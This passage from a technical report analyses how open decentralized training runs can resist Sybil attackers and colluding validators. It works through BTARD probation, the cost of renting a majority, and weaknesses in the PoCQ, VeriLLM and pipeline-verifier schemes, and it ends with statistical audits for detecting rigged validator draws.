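1. A newcomer announces its public key and starts with an empty public record. The peers can store these records in a distributed hash table, a lookup table that they keep jointly without a central server.
2. At every step, the newcomer computes a gradient on its own minibatch and adds a signed hash of the gradient to its record. The others leave this gradient out of the average. The newcomer can't average other peers' slices or serve as a validator.
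3. The random draw assigns validators to recompute some of the newcomer's gradients. A validator either approves an entry or accuses the newcomer.
4. After T approved entries, the newcomer becomes a trusted peer, and its gradients count.
5. It must still add a hash at every step. The group bans it for a single missing or wrong entry. When it serves as a validator, it enters the hash of the gradient it has recomputed.

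The group considers at most one newcomer for every two trusted peers at a time, and the rest wait in a queue. With 16 trusted peers, up to eight newcomers can be on probation at once.

The procedure needs a founding group. If nobody were trusted at the start, nobody could check the first newcomers, and the limit on how many could join would be zero. The founders need some other way to know that most of them are honest.

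Each name must also have its own minibatch. If every name were assigned the same examples, an attacker could compute the gradient once and submit it under all of them, so a single card could support a thousand names. BTARD prevents this by giving each peer a different seed. Gorbunov and colleagues also have to assume that nobody knows a shortcut for computing gradients, since an attacker who could compute them twice as fast as everyone else could support twice as many names.

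### Splitting one card between two names

An attacker with one card might register two names, A and B. At each step it computes the gradient for only one of them and posts a random hash for the other. Let s be the share of steps in which it does the work for A. If all validators are honest, A passes each check with probability s and all T checks with probability sᵀ. B passes them all with probability (1 − s)ᵀ. The expected number of names that become trusted is therefore

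sᵀ + (1 − s)ᵀ.

| Share of work done for A | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| 70% | 1 | 0.58 | 0.028 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.002 |

If T is greater than 1, splitting the work lowers the expected number of trusted names. For any s between 0 and 1, sᵀ is smaller than s and (1 − s)ᵀ is smaller than 1 − s, so their sum is less than 1. Likewise, if an attacker with c cards divides their time among any number of names, the shares add up to c, and raising each share to the power T can only reduce the total. The attacker can expect at most c trusted names, and can reach that number only by giving each name a full card.

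### How long probation lasts

As with any other target, an honest validator checks a given newcomer in about m(1 − δ)/n of all steps. Collecting T approvals from honest validators therefore takes an average of

T·n/(m(1 − δ)) steps.

For T = 10, 16 peers, two checks per step and seven attackers, this is 10 × 16/(2 × 9/16), or about 142 steps. That would take a little over an hour at the pace of Gorbunov and colleagues' language-model run.

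Each name must keep posting hashes, which stops an attacker from building up names one after another. After earning trust for one name, the attacker can't move its card to the next, because the old name still needs a gradient at every step. It could post random hashes for the old name instead. But in this example, an honest validator checks a given attacker with probability 0.075 per step, so the old name would survive another 142 steps only about once in 65,000 attempts.

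Ten approvals are probably too few. Gorbunov and colleagues want probation to last long enough for the model to recover from an attack and make some progress before banned attackers can return. They note that a tenth of total training time is more than three times the longest recovery they observed when almost half of the peers attacked, and that a hundredth is enough when about a fifth attack. In their 25,000-step image-classification runs, a tenth is 2,500 steps, during which a newcomer would collect about 176 honest approvals at the rate above.

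A long probation is hard on honest volunteers. None of their work during this period improves the model, and if their connection drops for one step, they have to start again.

#### Approvals from accomplices

The formula for the waiting time counts only approvals from honest validators, but the group can't tell which validators are honest, so any T approvals are enough under the rule as written. A newcomer in the example collects ten approvals in about 80 steps, and on average more than four of them come from attackers, who may not have checked anything.

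This makes splitting a card more rewarding. A name that gets half of a card's time passes a check if the validator is an accomplice, or if the validator is honest and picks a step in which the attacker did the work. The probability of passing is 7/16 + 9/16 × 1/2 = 0.72. The name passes ten checks with probability 0.037, so two such names yield 0.07 trusted identities on average instead of 0.002. This is still far below the one identity the attacker would get by working honestly. Requiring 21 approvals instead of ten brings the average back to 0.002.

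An attacker can still get lucky even when the average is low. Gorbunov and colleagues calculate that an attacker who splits one card evenly among k names has a k^(−Tk) chance of getting all of them trusted, and can keep trying until it briefly holds a majority. For two names and T = 10, that chance is about one in a million. But this calculation again assumes honest validators. If seven of the 16 validators are accomplices, the chance rises to about one in 740. Gorbunov and colleagues propose raising T until the chance is negligible, and the group should account for the accomplices' approvals when it calculates T.

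### What attackers can still do

Colluding validators save computing power because they can approve a target without repeating its work, and they can copy the target's published hash into their own records. With 16 peers and two checks per step, each peer is a validator in an eighth of all steps. Seven attackers therefore have nearly a full card to spare on average, which could support one more identity. Gorbunov and colleagues conclude that attackers' computing power must stay below half of the total by some margin, and expect that margin to be small.

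Attackers can also return after a ban. In the 16-peer example, an attacker must compute about 142 gradients to pass each probation, then submits an average of 13 false ones before the next ban. More checks don't improve this ratio, because they shorten probation as much as they shorten the attack. The ratio depends almost entirely on T. An attacker who keeps returning can attack in about one step out of T + 1, which is 9% of the time for T = 10 and 0.6% for T = 176.

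The convergence theorems don't cover this situation because they depend on attackers eventually running out of identities. Gorbunov and colleagues call the admission rule a heuristic and offer no convergence proof for it. They argue from their experiments that training can succeed with a constant clipping radius, even though clipping slightly biases the average. But the attackers in those experiments did not return after being banned.

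An attacker could also exploit the queue. With 16 honest trusted peers in the group, it could fill all eight probation places with names that post random hashes, and replace each name as soon as the group bans it. If the draw treats all 24 peers alike, a third of the checks will fall on the attacker's names. With two checks per step, that leads to two accusations every three steps, and each accusation makes every honest peer recompute a gradient. The attacker could thus increase every honest peer's work by two thirds without owning a graphics card, and honest newcomers would wait behind its names in the queue.

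Rejecting newcomers on a single validator's word would avoid these recomputations, but if seven of 16 validators were attackers who rejected every honest newcomer, only 0.3% of honest newcomers would pass ten checks. A small deposit for each place in the queue, refunded when the newcomer completes probation, would discourage flooding without letting a single validator reject newcomers.

### Attackers who rent their machines

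BTARD's admission rule requires computing power for each identity, but attackers can rent it. The limit on newcomers slows attackers down but doesn't keep them out. Suppose 16 honest peers run two checks per step with T = 10, and only an attacker wants to join. The attacker puts eight rented cards through probation and becomes a third of the trusted group. The limit then rises to 12 newcomers, and by adding nine more cards the attacker gets 17 of 33 places.

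If newcomers are as likely to be checked as anyone else, the two probations take about 285 steps, or two and a quarter hours at 28.6 seconds per step. The attacker needs about 30 hours of card time, so a majority costs $30 at a rental price of $1 per hour. Requiring 176 approvals raises the cost to about $530 and the elapsed time to about 40 hours. The attacker must then keep paying for all 17 cards to hold its majority, but it may not need to for long, because it can use BTARD's mutual-removal rule to expel all 16 honest peers and still have one identity left.

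A majority costs an attacker more when the honest peers have more computing power, so small runs are the most exposed. Pluralis's public dashboard for an eight-billion-parameter run on Agora at one point showed a combined speed of 28,420 trillion operations per second, nominally equal to about 29 Nvidia H100 cards. Pluralis operated 92% of this capacity, and outside contributors together supplied the equivalent of two or three cards. If the run had relied on those volunteers alone, an attacker could have outmatched them by renting three H100s.

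The peers that trained Covenant-72B would have been much more expensive to outmatch. Lidin and colleagues expected each peer to have at least eight Nvidia B200 cards, and an average of 16.9 peers contributed to each round, which makes at least 135 cards. But the eight-card minimum also kept out almost everyone without access to a data center.

### Evidence from open training runs

There is little public evidence of how often people join open runs under several names. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) reports on an earlier run that trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters, paid participants for their contributions and let anyone join without identification. It describes how participants could earn money without doing the work, either by copying another peer's update before the deadline or by registering several times and uploading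 the same update under each name. It does not report how many participants tried either method.

Their defense was to give each peer different data and apply the scoring test that the Covenant-72B run later used. In that run, an average of 24.4 peers submitted updates each round, and 7.5 of them had their updates left out of the combined update. The system excluded updates that looked like copies, but it also excluded low-quality ones and never accepted more than 20 per round, so 7.5 is not a count of cheats.

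Counting identities doesn't reliably show how many participants there are either. Lidin and colleagues found at least 70 identities among Covenant-72B's contributors and call this a lower bound on the number of participants, because an identity can change owners. But one owner can also hold several identities, so there could have been fewer than 70 participants.

The payment rule in the 2025 run discouraged participants from splitting their computing power among several peers. Each peer's reward depended on the square of the difference between its score and the lowest score. If that difference were proportional to computing power, ten cards working as one peer would earn 10² = 100 units, while the same cards working as ten peers would earn 1² each, or 10 in total. This deters people who want money but not a saboteur who wants influence, because the 15 best peers all had equal weight in the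 average. A saboteur would do better with several identities that each scored just high enough to be among the 15.

### What an extra identity costs

Several other barriers can supplement or replace probation. They differ in how hard they make it for an attacker to add another identity and in which honest people they keep out.

Requiring a deposit from each peer makes an attacker pay the same amount again for every additional identity, but the attacker gets the deposit back for each identity the group never catches. A patient attacker therefore loses only the use of the money while it is held. Deposits also exclude volunteers who have a graphics card but little cash.

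Verified identity can be a much stronger defense. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, trusted certification is the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks completely. The certifier must ensure that nobody gets two certificates, which in practice takes a manual or in-person check, and must revoke lost and stolen ones. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) uses a registry that refuses unverified accounts. The registry has to stop fake participants before they submit anything, because an attacker can make their updates differ enough to look unrelated. Such checks suit a consortium of hospitals better than anonymous volunteers.

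Online accounts are a much weaker form of identification. Pluralis requires contributors to Agora to have a free account with Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. It ties each machine's key to that account but issues a separate key for every graphics card, so one person can hold many keys. Opening a second account takes little more than another email address.

Hardware attestation ties an identity to a physical device. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip, which the chip uses to sign a statement that it is genuine. If the group accepts only one identity per chip, an attacker needs a separate device for each identity. But the attacker can rent devices by the hour, and anyone who extracts a chip's key can imitate that chip. Attestation also excludes people whose hardware has no such key. Douceur warns that the manufacturer becomes a central authority, even if the group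 doesn't think of it as one.

Pluralis' *Quick Start* also requires a machine to exchange messages with the run's North American peers in less than 80 milliseconds, and warns that machines elsewhere are routinely rejected. This excludes most of the world's volunteers but hardly affects an attacker, who can follow the guide's instructions to rent machines in North America.

Requiring an invitation forces an attacker to win someone's trust, but it also excludes people without contacts in the group. Two earlier runs over the internet, INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience, accepted only approved participants. Invitations become risky when members can admit others without a central decision. If three members must vouch for each newcomer, three admitted attackers can admit any number of false identities. Douceur shows that even honest vouchers can be misled if they test applicants at different times.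 If 12 honest members vouch in separate groups of three, one machine can present a different name to each group and obtain four identities.

| Barrier | What one more identity costs an attacker | Whom it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient probation | A card's full computing time for as long as the identity lasts | People with slow machines or unreliable connections |
| Deposit | Tying up the money, or losing it if caught | People without spare cash |
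| In-person verification | Another person's cooperation or a forged identity | Anonymous volunteers and people far from a certifier |
| Free online account | Another email address | Almost nobody |
| Hardware attestation | Buying or renting another device | Owners of hardware without a built-in key |
| Invitation | Gaining the trust of the required members, then nothing once enough attackers are in | People without contacts in the group |

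An open run can combine these barriers by verifying its founders and admitting everyone else through probation. If it also reserves half of the validator slots for the founders and they are all honest, newcomers can make at most half of the checks worthless, however many names an attacker registers. The number of checks still has to grow with the number of peers. The run must also limit the newcomers' combined weight in the average to less than half, or an attacker with enough names could overcome the clipping. These limits apply to honest newcomers too, so the founders keep control of the run even if volunteers eventually do most of the work.

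## Judging a published assignment scheme

A scheme can choose its validators at random and still let attackers evade them. To check for this, a reviewer can list the scheme's steps in the order they happen and answer six questions.

1. When does a peer commit to its work? From this step on, the group must be able to detect any change to the result.
2. When could an attacker first work out the assignment? This is the moment when the last input to the draw becomes known, which may be well before the step where the algorithm makes the draw.
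3. Who can influence the seed? Anyone who contributes last, or who can withhold or retry a contribution, has a choice of outcomes, and the reviewer should count them.
4. What share of the validator slots can one party buy? This depends on the price of an identity and on whether reputation or deposits bring extra slots.
5. What makes a verdict binding? It may rest on a calculation that anyone can repeat, on a vote, or on trust in the validator. False accusations and false approvals need separate answers.
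6. What happens when a validator stays silent? If silence costs less than a false approval, colluding validators will stay silent.

### A committee known in advance

*PoCQ* describes a scheme for hospitals that train a model together without sharing patient data, so validators can't recompute an update. Instead, each worker sends its update to a committee of four to six peers, who compare it with the other updates they hold. In the experiments, a validator rejected an update if its size was far from the median in at least two of the model's four layers, or if it pointed against the median direction.

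Each worker publishes a signed hash of its update, with the size of the change in each layer, and reveals the update to its committee only after the list of hashes closes. But according to the text, validators are "already fixed at the start of the round by the previous block hash", so a worker can look up its committee before committing to anything. Publishing the hashes first does stop attackers from fitting their updates to that round's honest updates, which nobody has revealed yet.

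Knowing the committee is useful to an attacker when accomplices hold a majority of its seats, because the attacker can cheat in those rounds and behave honestly in all others. With four attackers among 20 peers, a given attacker gets such a committee in about 0.5% of rounds, and with nine attackers in about 23%. Both figures assume random committees, equally likely committee sizes and equal voting weights.

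In a favourable round, the attacker can submit its update with every sign reversed. The layer sizes stay the same, so only the direction test can reveal the attack. Each validator publishes a number for the direction it measured, but other peers can't verify it without the updates, so the attacker's accomplices can invent a number that passes. Only a worker whose update was rejected may challenge a vote, and the attacker has no reason to challenge an approval.

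*PoCQ* is also wrong to claim that no node can influence who audits it, because the peer that produces the block can. A lottery weighted by reputation chooses this leader, which assembles a block containing the round's hashes, the votes and a timestamp. Since the scheme doesn't require proof of work, the leader can change the timestamp slightly and hash the block again with almost no computation. With four attackers among 20 peers, the leader would need about 200 tries to give a chosen accomplice a colluding committee in the next round. The same block hash feeds the next leader lottery, so the leader can also look for a hash that improves an accomplice's chances of winning it.

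The scheme could fix both weaknesses by making the committees depend on a public random number that appears after the list of hashes has closed, such as a later drand round. Nothing else in the protocol would have to change, because workers already wait until then to send their updates to validators.

#### The bad-mouthing experiment

*PoCQ* tests its defense against validators who reject every update they receive, an attack known as bad-mouthing. Twenty simulated peers trained a model to classify colon tissue images over 50 rounds, with the data split unevenly among them. Without attackers, the model reached 77.59% accuracy.

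| Attackers among 20 peers | Bad-mouthing validators removed | Honest peers suspended | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bad-mouthing | 3 | 0 | 76.65% |
| 6 bad-mouthing | 6 | 0 | 76.77% |
| 9 bad-mouthing | 9 | 0 | 75.80% |
| 6 bad-mouthing and 4 poisoning | 6 | 4 | 67.72% |

The layer sizes are public, so any peer can repeat the size test and expose a validator whose vote contradicts the result. This explains why the defense works equally well against three attackers and nine. In the last row, the poisoners kept their updates within the normal range, and the defense removed none of them. With six attackers expelled and four honest peers suspended, the poisoners made up four of the ten active peers.

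These attackers were easy to catch because they rejected everything. A more careful attacker could reject only selected rivals and claim they had failed the direction test. A rejected rival could then challenge the vote, and the validator would have to disclose the updates it had used or be expelled. This protects reasonably well against false accusations, but the scheme has no equivalent protection against false approvals, which the experiment did not cover.

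The scheme also leaves gaps on the remaining questions. An identity is a public key, so whoever admits the hospitals has to limit one party's share of identities. That limit is essential because the median follows the majority. When eight of the 20 peers reversed their updates, accuracy was still 77.6%, but with ten it fell to 13.2% and the scheme excluded 96% of honest updates. Ignoring a challenge leads to expulsion, but a validator's failure to vote isn't among the five listed grounds for it.

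### Verifiers drawn before the work

*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a scheme for checking inference, where servers run a finished language model for users. A scheduler assigns each request to one worker and several verifiers, using a verifiable random function so that others can confirm it followed the rules.

The scheme makes two kinds of draw. In the first, the scheduler chooses the worker and the verifiers at the same time, before any work begins. The second takes place after the verifiers have committed to their results, and it decides which of their numbers they must disclose.

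The early draw is a poor model for gradient checking. The scheduler holds the private key, so it knows every assignment first and could warn a worker that its verifiers are honest. It also publishes the output and proof of each draw, from which anyone can derive the roles. Wang and colleagues argue that nodes can't tell whether they are serving a user or checking someone else, but this is true only if the scheduler delays publication until the work is finished.

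A scheduler that colludes with a user can also influence the draw, because the seed depends on the text of the request. Suppose 30 of 100 nodes collude and each request gets three verifiers. About 6% of draws would select both a colluding worker and a colluding majority of verifiers, so the user would have to try about 16 wordings on average. In a training run, nobody should be able to alter the draw's input in this way.

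The later draw is described in two ways, and the second has a weakness. In the main protocol, the scheduler applies its random function to all the published commitments. The security analysis instead uses a plain hash of those commitments, with the claim that nobody can predict the result when committing. But the last participant to commit can predict it, by computing the hash before publishing. If it had falsified half of its numbers, it would pass a check of 20 random positions only about once in a million draws, but it could try a million slightly different commitments on its own computer and publish one that passes, an attack known as grinding.

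#### What carries over to training

The most useful idea is that each verifier commits to its own result before it sees the worker's numbers, so it can't copy them. The commitment is a Merkle root, a single hash of a long list that lets its owner later prove any one entry without showing the rest. In gradient checking, a target could publish only a hash at first and release its values after the validator has committed to a recomputed gradient. This would catch validators who skip the work, unless the target is colluding with them.

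The sampled positions should be used only to prove that the validator did its work. Wang and colleagues calculate that if a share α of the numbers is wrong, reducing the chance of missing the error to δ takes about (1/α) × ln(1/δ) samples. With 1% of the numbers wrong and a 1% chance of a miss, that is 461 samples. If a poisoner changed only one number in 10,000, it would take about 46,000 samples to detect the change with the same chance of a miss. The validator should therefore compare the whole gradient and disclose only the sampled entries.

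The speedup that makes inference quick to verify doesn't carry over to gradients. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but a verifier that already has the whole answer can process all the tokens at once. Wang and colleagues put verification at about 1% of inference, although their timings of 33 milliseconds for verification and 1,278 for inference suggest 2.6%. Training already processes all the tokens of a text together, so repeating a gradient computation takes as much work as doing it the first time.

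Checks that take little compute also make large appeals possible. A rejected worker can demand a second, larger committee, and if that committee accepts the work, the verifiers who rejected it lose part of their deposits. The formula in *VeriLLM* requires at least 58 verifiers for an appeal to reach the right verdict 99% of the time when 70% of verifiers are honest. Each check takes 1% of the compute of an inference, so 58 checks take little more than half the compute of one inference. In training, 58 checks would occupy 58 peers for a whole step.

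The chosen tolerance wrongly rejects 1.9% of honest results, which may be acceptable when workers can appeal and the penalty is a fine. That rate would be too high for BTARD, where every dispute ends in a ban. Verifiers who fail to disclose their sampled numbers also lose part of their deposits, which gives them a reason not to disappear after the second draw.

### Verifiers whom everyone must trust

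Dolatabadi and colleagues avoid the assignment problem by placing verifiers they assume are honest between the stages of their pipeline. Each verifier keeps a running average of past messages and flags a worker whose message differs too much from that average, without repeating any of the worker's calculations.

In their test over the internet with 128 workers, the verifiers were 32 "trainer" nodes, which already routed data between the workers. A dishonest trainer node could let poisoned messages through, alter them itself or ban honest workers, but the threat model excludes these attacks. The first three questions matter little here because there is no draw. A reviewer should instead ask who operates the trainer nodes and who can replace them.

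The scheme also assumes that honest workers handle the first and last stages of the model and that attackers make up less than half of the workers at every stage. All workers must be honest during a warm-up period, which lasted 1,000 of the 5,000 steps in the main experiments.

The last assumption can fail even when attackers are a small minority overall. In the main experiments, each of the 16 stages had eight workers, exactly two of them malicious. If the same 32 attackers had been placed at random among the 128 positions, there would have been a more than 80% chance that at least one stage had four or more attackers. Dolatabadi and colleagues give a formula for the number of attackers that random placement can tolerate. For a system of this size and a 5% risk of failure, the result is negative, so it offers no guarantee.

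Comparing messages with an average also misses some attacks that recomputation would find. The verifiers caught every worker that reversed the signals it sent forward through the model, but none that reversed the gradients they sent back or flipped the signs of some gradient entries. Under these undetected attacks, training ended with a loss between 3.89 and 3.99, compared with 3.82 without attacks. In a test with mixed attacks and three attackers among the eight workers at each stage, the system found 92% of the attackers, but about one in six of the workers it flagged was honest.

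The peers in Covenant-72B must likewise trust the validator that scores their updates. Lidin and colleagues say that the Bittensor blockchain coordinates the run, but they do not say who selects the validator or who checks its decisions.

### Testing a running system

A sound design can still fail in operation if validators skip checks, messages arrive late or the software has errors. Wang and colleagues tested a ten-node prototype by introducing four kinds of fault, including shortened answers and verifiers that did no work. The system caught more than 99.8% of each kind, on average within three seconds. These figures measure how reliably verifiers recognize a fault in work they examine, but not how often the assignment sends a peer's faulty work to an honest validator.

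#### Planted faults

The group can also use the harmless errors that keep validators attentive to measure its real catch rate. A few test peers commit to sealed statements that their next gradients are false, then open the statements after the deadline for accusations. The group then counts how many of these faults the validators reported.

If a group of 100 peers makes five checks per step, a planted fault should be caught with probability 0.05. If half of the validators approve everything without looking, that probability drops to 0.025. With 100 planted faults, the expected number of catches is five if every validator does the checks and 2.5 if half don't, a difference too small to distinguish from luck.

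With 510 planted faults, the group would expect 25.5 catches if the true catch rate is 0.05 and 12.75 if it is 0.025. It can raise an alarm if it sees 17 or fewer. The chance of a false alarm at a rate of 0.05 is slightly less than 5%, and the test detects a drop to 0.025 about 91% of the time. Five test peers that each plant a fault at every step would finish in 102 steps.

A complete failure shows up much sooner, because checks that work as expected have a less than 5% chance of catching none of 59 planted faults. Small shortfalls take much longer to find, since telling a catch rate of 0.04 from one of 0.05 with similar reliability requires about 3,700 faults. A test with 510 faults would probably have revealed the gap in BTARD's largest experiment, where bans took two to three times as long as the calculation predicts.

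Colluding validators can report planted faults honestly, so the measured rate is an upper limit on how often an attacker's own false gradients are caught. With 30 attackers among the 100 peers, a measured rate of 0.05 means the probability of catching them is only about 0.035.

#### Who meets whom

If someone is steering the draw, the record of assignments may show it. With 16 peers and one check per round, each of the 240 ordered pairs of validator and target should come up about 100 times in 24,000 rounds. The highest of the 240 counts will typically be around 127 by chance, so a count above 140 would be suspicious.

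Suppose seven attackers can choose between two results in every draw, as they could if the group left out a missing string. Each of the 63 pairings of an attacker with an honest validator would come up only about 26 times instead of 100. The group could notice so many low counts without knowing who the attackers are. Real groups change over time, so the expected counts must account for which peers were present in each round.

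This test can't detect attackers who merely know the assignments in advance. In PoCQ, for example, the committees could look random even if attackers used that knowledge to decide when to cheat.

#### Silence at convenient moments

The group should also record when peers disappear. In the earlier example based on Agora's turnover, about 20 of 607 departures would fall by chance between a commitment and its reveal. Forty such departures would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 runs, so a group that sees that many should suspect deliberate aborts or attacks on honest peers' connections.

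Counting absences for each target peer can reveal less obvious patterns. If validators normally miss 2% of their checks, 40 checks on one target should produce about one absence. Five or more would occur by chance only about once in 850 cases. Either the target is silencing its validators, or some of them are protecting it.

Aborted draws are harder to sort by outcome because the missing string is unknown. A peer that lost its connection can reveal the string when it returns, and the others can check it against the commitment and work out what the draw would have been. If a peer's missing strings would repeatedly have sent an honest validator to the same few targets, its connection problems are probably not accidental. BTARD bans a peer after its first abort, so this comparison is mainly useful in groups that let silent peers return.

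#### Approvals that turn out to be wrong

When a second validator repeats an approved check and finds a false gradient, the group should record who gave the original approval. Detecting a validator that approves everything takes many repeated checks. If 2% of gradients are false, about 2% of that validator's approvals will be wrong, and the group must repeat 149 of its checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one false gradient.

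The pattern of errors helps identify the cause. A lazy validator will wrongly approve work from many different targets, whereas a colluding validator will wrongly approve work from the same few. If the overturned approvals mostly come from pairs with different types of graphics card, the group should check its numerical tolerance before banning anyone.
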